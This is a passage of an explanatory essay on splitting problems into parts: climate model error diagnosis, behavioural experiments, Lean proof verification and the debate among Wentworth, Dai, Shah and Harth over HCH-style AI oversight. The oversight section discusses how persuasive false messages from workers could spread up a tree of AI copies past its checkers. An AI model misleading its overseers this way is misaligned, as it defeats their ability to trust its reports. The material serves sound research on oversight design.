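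In a more recent case, a climate model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research became too warm when scientists gave it new data on emissions. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was the part that simulates clouds, since cloud formation depends on particles in the air. A large model has too many possible combinations of changes to try them all, so the scientists also needed to know enough physics to guess where to look.

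As O'Loughlin points out, a defender of Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the clouds caused the error only in combination with the rest of the model, so nobody can say how much of it was their fault. An invented example shows what is right about this answer:

| | Old cloud module | New cloud module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old emissions data | no error | no error |
| New emissions data | 1°C too warm | 3°C too warm |

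If modellers change the emissions data first, the data add 1°C to the error and the clouds add 2°C. If they change the clouds first, the clouds add nothing and the data add 3°C. Neither order is the correct one, so the two causes have no true shares of the error. Modellers can still learn that going back to the old clouds removes 2°C of it. Lenhard and Winsberg are right if they mean that blame cannot always be divided among the parts, but wrong if they mean that modellers can never find a part whose repair would help.

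O'Loughlin offers another explanation for the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg cite, which came from projects that compared models from different research centres. One such project, which began in 1989, involved 31 groups. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed in 1979 that modellers should change only one thing at a time if they want to understand cause and effect. A single group can follow this rule with its own model, but models from different centres differ in many ways at once.

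Each group also knew how it had tuned its own model but rarely published the details. No individual fully understood even one of the models. The obstacle may therefore have been that hundreds of scientists relied on one another's knowledge, as much as that the code was tangled. Even so, the 1989 project led to 26 diagnostic studies, several of which found sources of error.

These successes show that modellers can trace some errors, but not what share of errors they trace. A recent generation of models was a harder test. Several gave implausibly high values for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Castillo Brache (2022) used these models to revisit the argument in *Fixing High-ECS Models*, and acknowledged that working out what had gone wrong was not easy. The warming depends on many processes that reinforce or weaken one another, and nobody can yet check the models' values against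 the real one because carbon dioxide has not doubled.

### Experiments that do not add up

Experiments on human behaviour share no code that could tangle them together, and researchers can run each one separately. In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues argue that the results still often fail to combine. They take up a complaint the psychologist Allen Newell made in 1973. Psychologists were studying one question at a time, and Newell doubted that the answers would ever combine, even though each paper made a contribution.

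Their main example is the question of whether a group does better than the same number of people working alone. After a century of studies, the answers still conflict. Some studies find that groups do better because members share the effort, copy good solutions or correct one another's errors. Others find that groups do worse because people slack off, conform or quarrel.

Suppose one study gives a logic puzzle to paid groups of three and finds that groups do better. Another gives an estimation task to unpaid groups of eight and finds that they do worse. The studies differ in group size, task and pay, and any of these differences, or several together, could explain the conflict. With two options for each feature, there are eight combinations, and researchers have tried two. If ten such features matter, there are 1,024 combinations.

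A precise theory would tell researchers which features of an experiment they can ignore. Almaatouq and colleagues think this often works in physics but rarely in the behavioural sciences, where many interacting causes affect every outcome. Researchers therefore choose features such as the time limit more or less arbitrarily, and may not report them. A later review cannot recover comparisons that the original studies were not designed to make.

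Almaatouq and colleagues admit that their evidence is mostly their own reading of the literature, which cannot prove that integration fails in general. They also name exceptions, such as research on auctions, where theory and experiments have built on each other. The hidden-profile studies discussed earlier are a partial exception. Reviewers could combine their results because the studies used variants of the same task, but the average result does not predict how a particular group will do.

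As a remedy, they propose listing the features that might matter before running any experiments, then testing combinations drawn from the whole list. Researchers then know how the conditions behind any two results differ. If groups of three do better on puzzles whether or not they are paid, pay is probably not the explanation. This makes results easier to combine, but only with respect to features that somebody thought to list. A larger design also needs far more participants, and without a good theory researchers may use them to test combinations from which they learn little.

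### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can state exactly what one part of an argument uses from another, but they often leave some of this out of ordinary written proofs. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which language models write long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The system plans a proof as a set of sections, records which sections depend on which, and works on independent sections in parallel. A reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the sections it uses.

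The system then has a verifier read the whole proof, because sections that each look plausible may not form a valid proof when combined. One section may use another's result under the wrong assumptions, or a term may change meaning between sections. Suppose one section proves that a continuous function always reaches a highest value on an interval that includes its endpoints. A later section applies this result to 1/x between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. But 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0, so it has no highest value on that interval. Someone who reads only the later section and remembers the result loosely could easily miss the mistake.

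A proof assistant catches such mistakes. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs, and a computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Large Lean projects often start from a blueprint, which splits a theorem into smaller results called lemmas, states each one exactly, and shows which lemmas depend on which.

A blueprint for the theorem that there is no largest prime number could look like this, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

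1. Lemma A: every whole number from 2 upwards has a prime factor.
2. Lemma B: for every whole number n from 1 upwards, any prime factor of n! + 1 is larger than n.
3. Theorem: for every whole number n from 1 upwards, some prime is larger than n. This uses both lemmas. By Lemma A, n! + 1 has a prime factor, and by Lemma B that factor is larger than n.

Three people can work on these at the same time. The person proving the theorem can use both lemmas before anyone has proved them, because Lean allows a placeholder for a missing proof and warns that it is there. None of them needs to know how the others' proofs work.

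Lean also checks that the pieces fit. The third person can apply Lemma A to n! + 1 only with a proof that n! + 1 is at least 2. If somebody states Lemma A for every whole number from 1 upwards, it is false, because 1 has no prime factor. Lean will accept no proof of it, so the project gets stuck instead of producing a false theorem.

The best-known demonstration is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. A team led by Johan Commelin worked from a blueprint and finished in July 2022. Contributors could prove a lemma without understanding the whole theorem, which is close to what proponents of the factored cognition hypothesis hope for. But experts first had to write the blueprint and decide what each lemma should state. AI agents can now do some of this work too.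 Lin and colleagues describe LeanMarathon, a system that revises its blueprint as it goes and uses it to coordinate agents working in parallel.

### What people still have to read

A person who trusts Lean can skip the lemmas and their proofs. They have to read the final statement, every definition it depends on, and any axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof. A mistake in any of these can make a correct proof worthless. If someone defined "prime" as "odd number", Lean would accept a proof that there is no largest prime, but the proof would only show that there is no largest odd number. A bad definition that appears only inside a proof doesn't cause this problem, because it cannot change what the final statement means.

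Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* shows why the axioms matter. It presents a Lean proof that P is not equal to NP and has no missing proofs, but it adds two axioms, which it describes as classical results with published proofs. Lean has therefore checked only that the conclusion follows if both axioms are true as written. Whether P equals NP is still the most famous open problem in computer science, and a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the file would wrongly think it had been solved.

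By autumn 2026, AI developers were releasing major results in this form. Lin and colleagues mention ten OpenAI advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean certificate. On 26 October, the company announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a set of conditions that each involve at most three of them. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ settings to try. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ. OpenAI's model found a method whose time grows more slowly than that for every such c, and Lean has checked the proof.

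*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published both the manuscript and the Lean version, and noted that people still had to check what the formal statement means. Szeider (2026) checked it within weeks in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the manuscript gives. That limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who wants to use the manuscript's faster time has to rely on its written proof.

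Szeider also worked out when the method starts to save time. The version that achieves the manuscript's limit tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. This doesn't affect the refutation, because the hypothesis is about growth without limit, but the Lean statement doesn't show that the method would make software faster.

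### Whether an interface can say enough

These kinds of work differ mainly in whether an interface can state everything that the other parts rely on.

| Part | What others receive | What they may need but not receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A physics measurement | A number and its uncertainty | The conditions under which it holds |
| A module in a climate model | Values that it calculates during the simulation | Which errors elsewhere it cancels out |
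| A behavioural experiment | An effect and a description of the method | Features that the researchers did not think to report |
| A lemma in Lean | An exact statement | Nothing that the proof requires |

A lemma can have a complete interface because other parts of a proof depend only on the lemma being true, not on how it was proved. A cloud module affects the rest of a climate model through everything it calculates, including its mistakes. Modellers may have tuned other parts of the model to those mistakes without knowing it, in which case they cannot include that dependence in the module's interface.

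Scientists can write down more of what they do know. O'Loughlin suggests that climate scientists say in advance which errors they expect and compile a shared "error repertoire" of known errors to guide later diagnosis. Modellers have also begun to discuss their tuning more openly. If the group in the earlier example recorded that it had set the clouds to 16 to match the total, the colleague with the perfect dust module would know to have the clouds retuned before anyone rejected the module.

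## Whether evidence from human organisations applies to AI oversight

Much of the evidence that problems are hard to split comes from companies, software teams and research projects. An oversight scheme built from copies of one AI would differ from these, because copies don't compete for promotion and a developer can run thousands of them cheaply. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued on LessWrong that such schemes would fail much as human organisations do. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, replied that the differences might matter a great deal.

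### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

Wentworth called HCH, the tree of people who delegate to copies of themselves, an infinite bureaucracy. He warned readers that he was writing a deliberately one-sided rant, but its argument is serious. In his experience, people rarely find a good way to split a problem unless somebody has already split a similar one.

One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. The business owner knows what they want and the lawyer knows the law, but neither has the other's knowledge. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a much better result than the two of them working together. Companies have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries, but he saw no general solution.

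A commenter who had worked on engineering teams described a similar difficulty. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, and the best fix for a problem with a chip was to find out that the customer needed something else. The commenter said that ten people could design such a device if they constantly explained things to one another, but expected a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time to fail.

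Wentworth granted that some problems split well, as they do on production lines and in competitive markets where many suppliers sell interchangeable goods. He was also more optimistic about mathematics. But oversight by decomposition has to split a problem repeatedly, into smaller and smaller pieces. He argued that a single piece people can't split properly may spoil the whole answer.

That last step is too strong. A supervisor who recognises that a piece of the task is hard to split can give it whole to one capable worker, so the danger is a bad split that nobody notices. Wentworth's examples don't show how often this happens. The contract example also holds the owner and the lawyer to the standard of an ideal expert, but they may fall short of that and still do far better than the owner alone.

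### Different interests and expensive coordinators

Dai pointed to two differences between human institutions and HCH. People in an institution want different things, even if most of them are trying to help, whereas copies of one aligned overseer would share their goals. Institutions also economise on people, including coordinators, because people are expensive. A developer could add more coordinators to HCH cheaply.

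Dai drew on economists' explanations of why firms exist and why markets waste resources. He said these explanations all depend on people having different interests. Suppose a part costs £80 to make and is worth £100 to a buyer. Hoping for a better price, the seller claims it cost £110 and loses the sale. Two copies of an AI with the same goals would report the true figures and make the trade.

Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared the company's goals, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also argued that if extra coordinators were so valuable, companies would spend much more of their budgets on them. He acknowledged that this argument could be wrong, because managers may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence.

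One person's memories of start-ups are weak evidence, because colleagues can share a company's goals and still want their own ideas to win. AI agents are a better test because they have no careers to protect. In the coding trials described earlier, pairs of agents still did only about half as well as one agent with the whole task. This supports Wentworth's view that removing rivalry is not enough to make splitting a task work well.

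### Working out whose work was good

Wentworth's main answer to Dai was that even people who share goals find it hard to assign credit, that is, to work out which contributions made a result good or bad. Economists usually treat credit assignment as a way to motivate people, but Wentworth thought it was at least as important as a source of information. For example, people can learn from prices what is worth producing even if nobody is selfish.

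A commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about outings. The arguments mostly stopped after they agreed that anyone could go anywhere and pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Someone considering a dinner with a 50-in-a-million chance then only had to decide whether it was worth $50.

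The example shows that people with shared goals can still need a price. The price worked because one number captured what the others needed to know about an outing, and the risks could be added up. No fixed price would have worked for the earlier cuts to the rail line and the buses, because the harm from each cut depended on the other.

Dai accepted that prices save effort, but replied that effort is not necessarily a problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. Whether this answers Wentworth depends on why credit is hard to assign. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth described a one-off product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If the product fails, a worker will want to know whether their part was to blame. But if each part independently had a 1% chance of being faulty, the failure raises the chance that this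 worker's part was faulty only to 1.6%.

Free labour would solve this if inspectors could test each part separately. It would help much less if the parts were sound but didn't work together, or if the failure had destroyed the evidence.

### False messages that spread up the tree

Wentworth also worried about persuasive messages. A worker near the bottom of the tree might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is gripping enough, each reader passes it on, whether or not it is true. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, and a larger tree produces more such messages.

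The strength of this argument depends on how often readers catch false but gripping messages. Suppose each person reads ten reports, and one in 1,000 reports at the bottom of the hierarchy contains such a message. The table shows how many of these messages reach the top on average if each reader catches them independently.

| Share that each reader catches | Three levels of readers | Six levels of readers |
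| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.125 | 15.6 |
| 80% | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 95% | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

With ten reports per reader, a larger tree is more dangerous only if readers catch fewer than nine in ten bad messages. But copies of one overseer would not judge independently. If 5% of bad messages fool every copy, a six-level tree with 1,000 bad messages at the bottom delivers 50 of them to the top, whereas almost none would get through if each reader judged independently. Using copies removes rivalry, but it could make this problem much worse.

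Another commenter suggested that the tree would be safer if its members could run experiments. Wentworth agreed and said this would make him a lot more optimistic, since a test can expose a persuasive claim as false.

Dai still questioned the evidence from existing institutions, where everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own contribution. He asked how Wentworth could know from them that credit would remain a major problem once that reason was gone. He wanted a theory of why shared goals and unlimited labour would not be enough. The table is only a toy version of such a theory, because nobody has measured the catch rates. Dai was sceptical of HCH himself, so he and Wentworth disagreed mainly about what we can learn about it from companies.

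### What small human trials can rule out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to evidence from people. Before anyone played Ought's programming relay, he predicted that one of its puzzles might take over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 ten-minute turns, because explaining things takes so long. If supporters and critics both expected the relay to go badly, its failure is weak evidence about which of them is right about AI.

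Ought's test was also unusually hard. A commenter on a related post thought Ought had looked for tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would rule the idea out. Ought had discussed larger task trees, automatic task splitting and reusing earlier answers, which a small trial with people can't test well.

Human organisations are far smaller than the trees of agents that iterated amplification would approximate. If everyone asks two subquestions, 127 people fill a tree seven levels deep. Shah noted that a hundred rounds of amplification would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about a million trillion trillion. Nobody could run that many, so a model would have to be trained to imitate them, and Shah expected the imitation to be relatively poor.

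Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that people could defend any failed idea by saying it might work at a vastly larger scale. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger team does at least slightly better than the smaller one. Researchers can test this with small teams. Small size could explain why a single trial failed outright, but not why results got worse as researchers added workers.

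Wentworth did accept another of Shah's points, that a developer can design a careful way of working once and give it to every copy of a model, while a company has to train each employee. He thought that anyone whose proposal relies on this should say so, and that researchers should test it on people. The agent trials in which enforced rules let pairs do as well as a single agent are early evidence for Shah's point.

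### Why helpers may not replace time to think

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, argued that even perfect helpers might not make up for one person's lack of time. He compared a person who thinks about a problem for a hundred years with a person who has an hour and a tree of helpers. Both split the problem as they go, just as someone might multiply 12 by 17 by adding 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. But good questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, and the person with an hour has time for only a few rounds of questions.

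In Harth's simple model, each answer increases a person's progress by a fixed fraction. Suppose the person with an hour asks 20 questions, and each answer adds 50%. Their progress grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If the lone thinker, who has a century, gains only a thousandth as much from each question, they need about 16,200 questions to catch up. At one question a minute for eight hours a day, that takes 34 days.

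The person with an hour could ask the helpers which questions to ask. Harth thought this would not help much, because finding the perfect questions should be roughly as hard as solving the problem. The helpers also have to put everything in writing. The person at the top never gains the intuition that comes from working through many examples, and may never hear of a discovery that a helper wrongly thought irrelevant.

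Harth supported his model with invented examples and his own experience of writing the posts, so the steady growth is a guess. If each answer instead took a person a fixed share of the way to the solution, a few answers would be enough no matter how hard the problem was. A developer could also let AI helpers work for much longer than an hour, but the human supervisor's time would still be limited.

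The argument applies less to debate, where the AIs choose how to split the problem and the judge only has to follow their reasoning. Harth thought debate had about an 80% chance of avoiding fundamental problems, but he considered obfuscated arguments a serious practical difficulty.

### Which failures more labour would remove

The table sorts failures from earlier sections and from this exchange by whether easily made AI copies with shared goals would remove them. The judgements are rough.

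| Failure | Example | Would cheap copies with shared goals remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Programmers waited days for colleagues at other sites | Mostly, since another copy could answer at once |
| Rivalry | A manager avoids hiring a coordinator who would gain influence | Yes, if the copies really share goals |
| Lost notes | Relay players had to work out what earlier players had done | Mostly, since extra workers could keep and check the records |
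| Context that nobody can summarise | A physicist senses that a method will get messy | No, a reader would need similar experience |
| Unknown interactions | Three suitable prescriptions together harm a kidney | Only if workers can test enough combinations |
| Errors that nobody can locate | One of a thousand claims about a number's factors is false | Only if the tree is large enough to search for the error |

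Adding workers has limits even in the last two rows. Each extra part multiplies the number of combinations to test, so a large system soon has too many for any workforce. Drug combinations also need tests on real patients, which a larger tree doesn't speed up. Enough workers could factor any particular number, but the same workforce couldn't factor a sufficiently longer one.

The engineering commenter's later writing suggests a useful test for long tasks. If Alice leaves halfway through and Bob can continue smoothly after a short talk with her and a look at her notes, more labour will probably help. But as someone replied, Alice may not know while she is working which details Bob will need.

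Wentworth also thought supervisors could not delegate the task of telling real experts from impressive frauds. A supervisor who can't do this can hire someone to judge the experts, but then has to judge that person. One commenter proposed giving the whole question to many teams that criticise one another, and spending over 99% of the effort on checking. Wentworth answered that the supervisor still couldn't see what all the teams had missed. That is true for a new problem, but supervisors can learn something about how well the teams find errors by planting some in old problems and counting how many the teams catch.

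### Later positions

Neither Wentworth nor Dai seems to have changed position. In 2024, Wentworth wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that his main response to HCH was still to "run away screaming". He traced his disagreement with Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy, but some commenters said this misdescribed Christiano's view. Christiano did not reply. Shah did, and said that large organisations often do better than small ones and that human bureaucracies are a poor guide to AI ones.

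Wentworth thought there was a significant chance that people could successfully hand most alignment research to AI, though he didn't expect this to usually work. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he wrote that researchers would need to delegate some of it if powerful AI were close. He expected human understanding to remain the main limit, because people would have to tell real progress from worthless output. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai listed iterated amplification among the ideas whose problems he had tried to make clear.

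When Harth began writing his posts, he put the chance at 50% to 60% that Ought would fail to get people to solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook if each person worked for at most half an hour. By the end, he had raised it to 85%, mainly because of his own argument rather than any new experiment. According to Wentworth, Christiano had moved on to more foundational research by 2022, but that doesn't show he had accepted the case against his earlier work.
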